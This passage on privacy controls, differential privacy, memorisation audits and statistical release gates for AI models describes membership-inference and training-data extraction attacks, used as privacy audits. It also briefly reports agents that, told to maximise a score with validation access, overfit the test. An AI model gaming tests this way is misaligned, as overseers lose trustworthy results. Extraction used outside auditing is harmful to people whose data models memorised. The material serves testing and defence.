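Before it could trace data, Meta had to list its data assets, describe their structure and label their contents, which it says took multiple years. Integrating the controls with the company's many systems also took years. Early versions of the controls needed too much computing power to run on busy systems, so Meta redesigned them several times and made them ten times as efficient. A single complex requirement can still involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

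Some of the early designs failed. Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, a talk by a Meta engineer at the 2025 PEPR conference, names three approaches that looked sound, sped up the initial work and later forced a redesign:

- "Set it and forget it" passed policies along automatically from service to service, throughout Meta's systems.
- "One size fits all" used a single policy for every requirement based on purpose limitation.
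- "Run checks everywhere" put privacy checks on the server side of every data store, at one chokepoint that covered all callers.

Meta's own posts suggest two problems with the single policy. When data subject to several requirements came together, the annotations conflicted and engineers struggled to resolve them. An early rule language could also express fine legal distinctions, but engineers could not work out why the system had blocked their jobs. Meta replaced it with flat, readable labels and moved the exceptions into reclassification. This returned some of the principle's nuance from the automated rule to people and separate safeguards. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since engineers who don't understand a rule can't fix their code to meet it.

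Some jobs run ordinary program code that the SQL parser can't analyse, and for part of this work Meta still keeps the data in separate silos. Policy Zones would probably not have prevented the phone-number scraping that led to Meta's €265 million fine, because the lookup feature used the numbers for the purpose Meta intended.

All of these figures come from Meta, and they measure activity. Meta's posts don't give a rate of false blocks or missed violations, so many of the trillion checks could have been wrong. *PrivacyCAT*, which reports on two years of taint analysis at WhatsApp, comes from the same company. The closest independent evidence is indirect. Policy Zones is a form of information flow control, a family of techniques that restrict where data may go. Adam and colleagues found that Paralegal could express a broader range of policies than these techniques can. The difference matters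 for deletion, because labels can keep messaging data away from advertising but don't ensure that anyone ever deletes it.

### Build-time checks and runtime controls compared

A build-time check such as Paralegal and a runtime control such as Policy Zones make different mistakes.

| | Build-time check | Runtime control |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Forbidden paths in the code, including code that rarely runs | Forbidden flows in live use, including those that depend on a user's choices |
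| Misses | Unlisted destinations, and facts that exist only while the program runs | Flows through systems that lack the control |
| Typical false alarm | A path that the program never takes | A harmless statistic that inherited a label |
| Main cost | Labels, rules and a short wait on each change | Integration with every system, and computing power on every job |
| Effect of a block | A developer has to revise a change | A live job or feature stops |

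Meta uses both kinds of analysis to map its data flows. For example, users of Facebook Dating can enter their religion, which Meta promises not to use for personalising its other products. Static analysis of the code finds possible paths for this information but also reports some that never run. Meta therefore samples live requests and compares what went in with what came out. If "Atheist" goes in and appears in a log, the match is exact. The system also recognises "Buddhist" inside a longer record. But if "Catholic" and "Christian" go in and the log receives only a count of two, the comparison finds no match, and a person has to decide whether the count matters.

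Consent is the strongest reason to have a runtime control. A build-time check can confirm that the program tests whether a user has consented, but only a runtime check can use that user's answer. If the answer is wrong when it reaches the runtime control, the control will enforce the wrong choice. In another talk on the 2026 PEPR programme, Aziz and Wilson of Northeastern University describe how websites lose people's choices between the consent banner and the advertising systems that should apply them.

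A company the size of the insurer has little reason to build its own Policy Zones. It can check its labelled fields at build time and put a runtime filter on the few connections through which data leaves the company. For retention, it can follow the design software company Canva. Canva's engineers told the 2026 conference that they measure compliance directly, with daily audits across thousands of data stores, and need only a few lines of code per service.

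Both kinds of control also depend on someone translating the legal requirement into the right labels. Kirti and Marsala wrote in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* that translating purpose limitation into code is "not yet a well defined concept in the industry". Meta has since started using language models to help engineers break a requirement's text into tasks and find the datasets it affects. When Kirti and a colleague presented that workflow in 2026, they listed misread requirements and gaps in the map of data flows among its failures.

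## Measuring what a trained model reveals about its data

Neither Meta's Policy Zones nor deletion checks control what a model's outputs reveal about its training data. Suppose the health insurer trains a language model on old customer conversations, and a customer later asks the company to delete hers. Even if the insurer erases her messages from every database and passes every deletion check, the model may still complete "my policy number is" with her number.

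This happens because training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the training texts more probable. Most of what the weights pick up is common to many texts, such as grammar, but some of it is specific to individual texts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training sequence as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction is narrower and means prompting the model to output a memorised sequence. The dependable way to remove the customer's influence is to retrain the model without her messages, because the weights contain no separate record of her that someone could delete.

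*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports some estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) lists three things that increase memorisation: a larger model, more repetitions of the text in the training data, and a longer piece of the original text in the prompt. Removing duplicates should therefore help, but the insurer can't tell from that how much risk is left.

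### A limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy puts a number on that risk. Take two datasets, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that are identical except that *D*₁ also contains one customer's conversations. The training procedure *M* involves chance, so it can produce many different models from the same data. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible models,

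Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D*₁ and *D*₂ swapped. Here exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. If ε is close to zero, any given result is almost equally likely with or without the customer's data.

The δ term loosens the limit slightly, but setting δ too high can make the limit meaningless. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for NIST, gives the example of a program that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This program satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ is above 1/*n*. An insurer with a million customers therefore needs a δ far below one in a million.

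The definition also depends on the unit of privacy, which is what the two datasets differ in and can be a record, a user or a stretch of text. Near and Darais imagine a coffee stand where one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether she bought one latte more or less, but someone may still learn that she bought hundreds. Similarly, a per-message guarantee for the insurer would protect any one message but not the fact that a customer wrote about her depression every week.

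To see what ε = 2 allows, suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's conversations were in the training data. This would be revealing if the insurer had trained the model only on conversations with diabetics. The attacker examines the model and answers "member" or "non-member". Let *S* be the set of models that lead to the answer "member". The first probability in the definition is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies, and the second is its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. So

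TPR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ.

With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most 7.389 × 1%, or about 7.4%, of the members. Other values of ε give very different limits:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | practically 100% |

Even 7.4% is not negligible. If half of the people the attacker considers are members, an attack at this limit would be right about 88% of the people it labels as members, though it would miss most members. The limit holds however much the attacker already knows.

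Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences that someone could make without a customer's data. If the model learns from thousands of other conversations that a certain drug treats diabetes, someone can still use it to guess why she takes the drug.

### Spending a privacy budget

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step works as follows:

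1. The program draws a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, it computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights so that the model fits that example better.
3. It "clips" each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length *C* down to *C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the result to update the weights.

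Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. When many examples change the weights in the same direction, their combined effect is still detectable, so the method needs large batches and works best with very large datasets.

Each training step uses up some privacy, and the total is called the privacy budget. The simplest calculation adds up the values of ε, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. Over many thousands of training steps, this sum would greatly overstate the privacy loss, so engineers use a program called a privacy accountant to compute a tighter total from the amount of noise, the chance that an example enters a batch and the number of steps.

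The accountant needs only these settings, so a pipeline can compute the cost of a run before training starts:

```
# Declared limit, stored with the dataset
unit = one customer,  epsilon = 2.0,  delta = 1e-8

# The gate, run before any training job
planned = accountant(noise, sampling_rate, steps)
total   = combine(ledger, planned)
if total exceeds the declared epsilon or delta:
    refuse the run
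```

Suppose the insurer has already trained two models on the conversations, at ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.7, and a team plans a third at 0.6. Adding these gives 2.1, so the gate blocks the run. The team can add noise, train for fewer steps or ask the requirement's owner for a waiver. The ledger should also include discarded models whose results influenced the settings for the next one. For systems that answer analysts' queries, Near and Darais warn that having to refuse new queries "may be extremely problematic". Losses still add up if the budget is reset every month, so a limit of 2 per month on the same data allows 24 in a year.

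This gate is more reliable than most because it checks a mathematical limit rather than a sample of the model's behaviour. But it relies on the training code adding the noise specified in its settings.

### Canaries, membership inference and extraction

A team can check that assumption, or test a model that has no such guarantee, by attacking the model. Three kinds of test are common.

**Planted canaries** are invented records that the team adds to the training data, such as a made-up customer with a made-up policy number. The team creates, say, 2,000 of them, puts a random half into training, and keeps the other half, which the model never sees, for comparison. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data that included canaries, and kept only generated canaries whose endings were hard for a model to predict, within a set range of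 difficulty. A model might produce a very predictable ending without having memorised it.

**Membership inference** is the attack from the worked example. A simple version computes the model's loss on a record (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. The team knows which canaries were in the training data, so it can check the attack's results on them. To test the attack on real records, the team also needs similar records that were not in the training data. Otherwise, the attack may only detect some other difference between the two groups, such as the year in which customers wrote the records.

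**The extraction rate** is the share of training passages that the model reproduces. The tester typically supplies the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether the model continues with the next 50. This is the easiest result to explain to a manager, but it can overstate or understate how much the model reveals about its training data.

Cooper and colleagues show how a measured extraction rate can be too high. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, measured on the newer passages, was 1.84%. So about 24% of the apparent extraction was predictable text. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in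 the training data.

The researchers' remedy is to set the threshold using passages the model did not see in training. The tester scores each passage by the probability the model assigns to the passage's ending. With 999 unseen passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the tenth-highest unseen passage. This also guards against flawed tests. If the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, seen and unseen passages score equally well, so none counts as memorised.

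The extraction rate can also greatly understate memorisation. For the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues set the memorisation threshold for Llama 3.1 70B using a newer book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some of the remaining memorised text would take longer than the age of the universe to extract by sampling. For a gate, the lower figure may well be the relevant one, as long as the record states the number of attempts. A different attack could still extract more of the memorised text.

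### Turning an attack into a verdict on ε

An audit uses the inequality for the attacker in reverse. If an attack achieves certain rates, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the insurer declares ε = 2, and an audit identifies 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ratio of these rates is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. Unless the result was luck, the true ε is therefore at least about 3 and the declaration is wrong. If the auditor trained 1,000 models with the test record and 1,000 without it, the lower limit on ε at 95% confidence is about 2.3, which is still high enough to refute the claim. With only 100 of each, the limit is about 0.8, which is too low to refute it.

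In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found a faulty implementation by auditing the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a new training method. The method reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

The auditors mislabeled one image and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST with this image and 100,000 without it. Their attack classified the image as a member of the training data if a model's loss on it was below 2.64. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. At that false-positive rate, ε = 0.21 would allow at most about 216 true positives on average. After a generous allowance for chance, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79.

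The code had mistakenly divided by the batch size when calculating how much a single example could change the gradient, although an earlier step had already accounted for the batch size. The noise was therefore too small by a factor of 4,096. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise. A budget gate would have passed this code because the privacy accountant would have used the intended amount of noise in its calculation, not the amount the code actually added.

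Tramèr and colleagues estimate that such an audit with 1,000 models, which would take only about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They also suggest a check that needs no attack. If one example can supposedly change the batch's gradient by at most *s*, then the gradient of a batch of *B* examples can't be longer than *B* × *s*. The faulty code failed this check, which would fit easily into an ordinary test suite.

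Training even a hundred copies of a large language model is impractical, so later work has looked for audits that need less computation. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) presents one that works with common privacy libraries during training and roughly doubles the computation required. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) tests the building blocks of a private algorithm one at a time. The test records the inputs each block receives, runs the block repeatedly on those inputs to estimate its privacy loss, and combines the estimates into an overall ε and δ without relying on the library's own accounting. A team could run this kind of test whenever the privacy code changes and reserve attacks on the whole model for releases.

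### Why a failed attack is weaker than a proof

An audit can refute a declared ε but can't confirm it. The proof behind DP-SGD covers every possible record and every attack, including those not yet invented, while a failed attack tests only one method on the records the auditor tried. Tramèr and colleagues say that failing to expose the fault with their mislabelled image would not have confirmed the method's privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for all images.

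An audit can measure far less leakage than the declared ε permits. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image classifiers trained with known values of ε. At a declared ε of 8, random canaries gave average estimates of 0.12 to 0.15. Canaries optimised for the audit gave about 0.39, more than double, with no change to the training method. The true figure could be anywhere between 0.39 and 8. A gate that required a measured ε below 1 would have passed these models, although the proof does not rule out an attacker identifying practically all members at a 1% false-positive rate.

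A gate should therefore use the proven ε as its limit and block the release if an audit result exceeds it. A low audit result does not justify declaring a lower ε. A model trained without differential privacy has no proven limit, and the tests show only that certain attacks failed.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Adding differential privacy only while fine-tuning an ordinary model would have taken less compute, but private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model has already memorised, so calling the result "private" would be misleading.

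The cost shows up in the benchmark scores, here in per cent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data and older recipe. The drop on TriviaQA is expected, though, because rare facts appear in few texts, and clipping and noise suppress such facts.

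Google also tested for extraction by prompting the models with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether they produced the next 50. It found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even counting near-matches, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

The ε = 2 guarantee applies to each copy of a sequence separately, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. Under the general rule for groups of records, two copies of a sequence double ε to 4, which raises the attacker's limit from 7.4% to about 55%. Seven copies raise ε to 14, which sets no practical limit. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a person whose address appears in many different sequences.

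VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so its δ is slightly above one divided by the number of sequences. A δ that large would permit a program that publishes one random training sequence in full. VaultGemma's noisy training doesn't do this, but readers can only tell from the description of the method, because ε and δ don't rule it out.

### NIST's guidelines for judging a claim

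NIST published the final version of its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in March 2025. NIST says the revision mainly made the draft's language more precise. The guidelines arrange the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid, with ε at the top, followed by the unit of privacy, then the correctness of the algorithm, security and access control, and finally the exposure that comes from collecting the data. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so if someone steals the insurer's original conversations, the noise added to the model no longer protects them.

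Near and Darais report in the draft that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, but those at the upper end do not always give meaningful protection. The draft recommends one user as the default unit and says that the choice of unit is in many ways more important than ε. Choosing a unit is difficult for text because, if one person's email describes another person's illness, it is unclear whose data it is.

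An acceptance criterion based on the draft can also give inconsistent results if it limits only ε. Engineers often calculate privacy loss in a different form and convert it to ε and δ at the end, choosing δ when they convert. The same guarantee can come out as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a gate that only requires ε ≤ 2 would pass the first version and block the second. The requirement therefore has to fix δ and the unit as well as ε, and the record should include the original parameters so that someone else can repeat the conversion.

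Noise also affects groups unequally. In the draft's example, a classifier trained on US census data with differential privacy was less accurate for minority races than for the majority at every ε tested. An insurer that lowers ε may therefore need a separate accuracy requirement for small groups of customers. The guidelines don't specify how to balance privacy and accuracy. Co-author Gary Howarth says there is "no simple answer" and that an organisation has to decide each time it applies differential privacy.

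### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's GDPR applies to a model itself only if the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

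For other models, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The same applies to the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only employees can access. Output filters may help only to prevent people from obtaining data through queries.

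The opinion lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for, along with careful selection of sources and removal of unneeded personal data. It also calls for tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, and treats passing them as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The company has to document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the documents don't show that the measures were effective, the regulator can find that the company breached its duty of accountability.

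An average extraction rate fits this standard poorly because the standard applies to each person. Even if the rate is one in a million, the model may still reproduce someone's medical history. Differential privacy fits better if its unit is a person, because its limit holds for every unit. The EDPB doesn't specify what value of ε would be low enough. A company that relies on a figure like VaultGemma's would still have to argue that ε = 2 per sequence makes the risk insignificant for someone who appears in a thousand sequences.

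## How many tests a threshold needs

Unlike the privacy budget gate, most gates on a model's behaviour test only a sample of inputs, so their results depend partly on luck. Suppose a team requires its assistant to handle at least 95% of safety prompts correctly, and the assistant gets 97 out of 100 right. Its true rate could still be below 95%. An assistant that handles only 94% of such prompts correctly would score 97 or better in about one run out of seven.

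A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For 97 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson method gives a range of 91.5% to 99%. Because that range includes rates below 95%, the result does not show that the assistant meets the requirement. If the assistant got 485 out of 500 right, also 97%, the interval would run from 95.1% to 98.2%, and the result would show that it meets the requirement. Both intervals assume that the team drew the prompts independently and at random.

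### The rule of three

The insurer's advice rule requires 95% confidence that the assistant gives disallowed answers on at most 1% of prompts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 1%, this first falls below 5% at *N* = 299, so an assistant at or above the limit would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time.

The general formula is *N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so

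*N* ≈ 3 / *p*.

By the rule of three, it takes about 300 tests with no failures to support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. Fifty such tests support only a rate below 6%.

The insurer needs 473 tests to tolerate one failure and 628 to tolerate two. It has to choose how many failures to tolerate before testing starts. If a team plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 473, the risk of passing a bad assistant rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

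The rule of three limits only false passes. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail at least one of 299 tests 78% of the time, and the gate would wrongly block it. To pass this assistant nine times out of ten and keep false passes at 5%, the insurer would need roughly 2,600 prompts. At one minute per answer, a nurse would need more than a working week to mark them.

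### ease.ml/ci

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a CI system that does this kind of calculation, using the requirement to work out how many test examples people have to label with the right answer. It is the founding design for statistical gates on models, and its calculations are still valid.

The user writes a condition with three variables: *n*, the accuracy of the new model; *o*, the accuracy of the old one; and *d*, the share of predictions on which the two differ. A typical script contains these settings:

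```
condition:    n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01
reliability:  0.9999
mode:         fp-free
adaptivity:   full
steps:        32
```

The new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, and the system may misjudge the difference by up to one point. Reliability is the probability that the whole process stays within that tolerance. The same test set has to last for 32 models. "Full" adaptivity means developers see every result.

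The mode determines how the system handles unclear cases. For the condition *d* < 0.1 ± 0.01, an estimate below 0.09 counts as true, one above 0.11 counts as false, and anything in between is "unknown". In "fp-free" mode the system rejects unknown cases to prevent false passes, and in "fn-free" mode it accepts them to prevent false blocks. Renggli and colleagues suggest fn-free mode for catching models of unacceptably low quality. That works for obvious blunders but is unsuitable for a safety limit, because every doubtful model passes.

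To calculate the number of labels, the system uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. For a single accuracy,

*N* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerance and δ the accepted probability of error (not the ε and δ of differential privacy). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this gives 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels. The number is so much larger than 300 partly because the team asked for 99.99% reliability, and partly because the formula has to work for any accuracy, including those near 50%, where chance matters most.

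To judge 32 models independently, the system divides δ by 32, so that the 32 chances of error still add up to at most 0.0001. The number of tests required depends on the logarithm of δ, so it rises only to about 63,000.

### Why each result uses up the test set

Those 63,000 labels are enough only if the developers don't see the results. If a developer tries ten versions of a prompt and keeps the one that passes, that version may be better, or it may just happen to suit these test questions. The next version builds on it, and after a few rounds the developer has partly fitted the model to the questions meant to test it.

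Renggli and colleagues handle this by counting. Each result is a pass or a fail, so a series of *H* results can turn out in 2^*H* ways. If the developer learns nothing else about the test set, each history leads to one particular next model, and all of these possible models are fixed before the testing starts. The system therefore makes sure that its estimates would hold for every history, by dividing δ by 2^*H*:

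*N* = (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For 32 models there are about 4.3 billion possible histories, but the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of that count, so the team needs just two and a half times as many labels as it would with hidden results. Using a fresh test set for each model would take about two million labels.

| Labels needed at 0.9999 reliability | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 5 points |
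|---|---|---|
| One model | 46,052 | 1,843 |
| 32 models, results hidden | 63,381 | 2,536 |
| 32 models, developers see each result | 156,956 | 6,279 |

Loosening the tolerance greatly reduces the number of labels needed because the formula divides by the tolerance squared. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds each. Two seconds may be enough to label a picture, but not to judge medical advice. A five-point tolerance lowers the number to 6,279, but the gate then can't distinguish 92% from 96%.

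After the 32nd model, the system requires a new test set and can release the old one to the developers. Another mode needs fewer labels but requires a new set as soon as a model passes. Every earlier model must have failed, so only one history of results is possible at each step, and 63,000 labels are enough again. This mode suits conditions that models rarely meet, such as improving by ten points.

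Counting histories covers the worst case, but reusing a test often does less harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, and the researchers found little overfitting in ordinary use. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. A release gate gives developers a reason to optimise for the test, so a team shouldn't count on overfitting staying low.

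*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reusing test examples leads to a wrong decision. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and a gate tested them on the same 2,000 examples. A gate that accepted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current version made about 390 promotions in 30 runs, 75 of which brought no real improvement. The paper's own gate, REUSE, reveals only its decisions and divides the permitted error among the possible histories, much like ease.ml/ci. It made about three promotions per run, none of them false.

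The final classifiers were still almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 points under the simple gate and 7.02 under REUSE. The false promotions did little lasting damage, at least on this task, but they matter more to a company that has to vouch for each release.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

An absolute threshold compares a build with a fixed number, while a regression test compares it with an earlier build. The insurer needs both. Under its 1% limit alone, the failure rate could rise from 0.2% to 0.9% without triggering an alarm. A regression test that allows a one-point loss could pass ten releases in a row that each lose a point, unless the team always compares with the same old version.

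Comparing two versions takes fewer labels if the team runs both on the same inputs and looks only at the cases where they differ, which is called a paired comparison. By the plain formula, which allows for a margin of error in each version, ease.ml/ci needs about 642,000 labels to measure *n* − *o* within one point when developers see each result.

Suppose the old version of an assistant fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails on 52. Treated as separate samples, these results are weak evidence of a decline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 10% of the time. Now suppose that both versions fail on the same 32 prompts, only the old one fails on another 8, and only the new one fails on another 20. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 prompts where they differ would be equally likely to be a failure for either version,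 and the new one would fail on 20 or more of them just 1.8% of the time. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt therefore gives much stronger evidence of a decline, even though the scores are the same.

ease.ml/ci uses the same idea to save labels. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so nobody has to find out which. When the models differ on at most 10% of inputs, the 642,000 examples shrink to about 67,000, and people need to label only the disagreements, about 2,200 for each new model.

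With language models, two runs of the same version can also disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of prompts. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so a team with 50 prompts can't make up for having too few by running each one a hundred times.

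### Many gates at once

If a build has to pass 20 independent gates, and each falsely blocks a good build 5% of the time, a good build has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing them all and is blocked the other 64% of the time. Developers who see this every week will start rerunning failed gates until they pass, which makes the 5% figure meaningless. Gates that tend to fail together block fewer good builds, but the problem remains.

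The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of gates. At 0.25% per gate, the 20 gates together block a good build about 5% of the time. The stricter gates also miss more real regressions, so each needs about twice as many tests to detect the same drop with the same 90% probability.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on what the 5% refers to. A typical regression test assumes that the build is fine and blocks it if the results make that implausible, so the 5% is a rate of false blocks, which add up across tests. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the model's failure rate is too high, and certifies the model only if the results make that implausible. The 5% is then a rate of false passes. If a build has to pass all 20 gates of this kind, one that violates a single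 requirement still has at most a 5% chance of getting through, so no correction is necessary. The insurer's advice rule is a test of this second kind, and correcting it would only make good builds harder to release.

Detailed feedback on many criteria also wears out a test set faster. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks whose users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. In the worst case, and over a certain range, the burden this reuse puts on the test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A team with 20 gates therefore has a good reason to show developers one overall verdict instead of 20 scores.

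### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A few tests are often not enough to tell whether an AI agent meets a threshold. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, accounts for this by computing a 95% interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

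In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 trials and about 83% after 100. After 200 trials it is just above 85%, and the verdict becomes a pass. The deployment gate releases the agent on a pass, blocks it on a fail and sends inconclusive cases to a person. The marketing assistant's gate described earlier also had a middle outcome, but that outcome depended on how low the score was, regardless of the number of tests.

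Agents are expensive to test. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. One hundred trials is about right if the team already knows that the old version passes 90% of the time. If the team has to measure both versions, the paper's own formula for regressions gives about 215 trials of each version.

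A sequential test reduces the cost by checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once it is strong enough. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false block and a 10% chance of a false pass. The program keeps a running total:

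- A passed trial subtracts 0.12, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
- A failed trial adds 0.69, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
- The agent passes if the total reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89.

The test reaches a decision after 20 passes in a row or five failures in a row, but most runs are mixed and take longer. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, so the test saves roughly half of the 100 trials. Bhardwaj's example gives an average of 34 for the 80% agent, which doesn't follow from the formula in the paper.

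The paper reports larger savings. Its experiments ran 7,605 trials with five models on three kinds of task and cost $227. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But the agents passed every trial, so the test always reached a verdict in the fewest trials possible. The 78% is therefore a best case, and an agent near the threshold would need many more trials. Since no agent got worse, the experiments also couldn't show that the shorter test still catches a decline.

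AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and how long its answers are. According to the paper, this detects changes with 86% power, while pass/fail testing has none. The pass rate never changed, so pass/fail testing had no change to detect. Nobody planted a change on purpose either, so there is no way to tell how many of the fingerprint alarms were real. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

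The claim of 100% savings relies on analysing stored records of earlier runs. This is a sensible way to check old behaviour against a new rule, but a new version has no stored runs, and the paper acknowledges that testing it for regressions requires running it.

### Looking at the results early

Wald's method lets a team check the results repeatedly, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't. If a team recalculates such an interval after every test and stops the first time it looks good, a bad build gets hundreds of chances to pass by luck. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats this as a form of p-hacking and recommends e-values, which measure evidence and stay valid no matter when the team stops.

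An e-value works like a bet. Suppose the insurer starts with €1 and bets that the failure rate is below 1%. Each clean test multiplies its money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of 0.8%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, a loss of 80%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the insurer can't expect to gain from any bet, and its chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching €20 is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same stopping rule to evaluations of language models.

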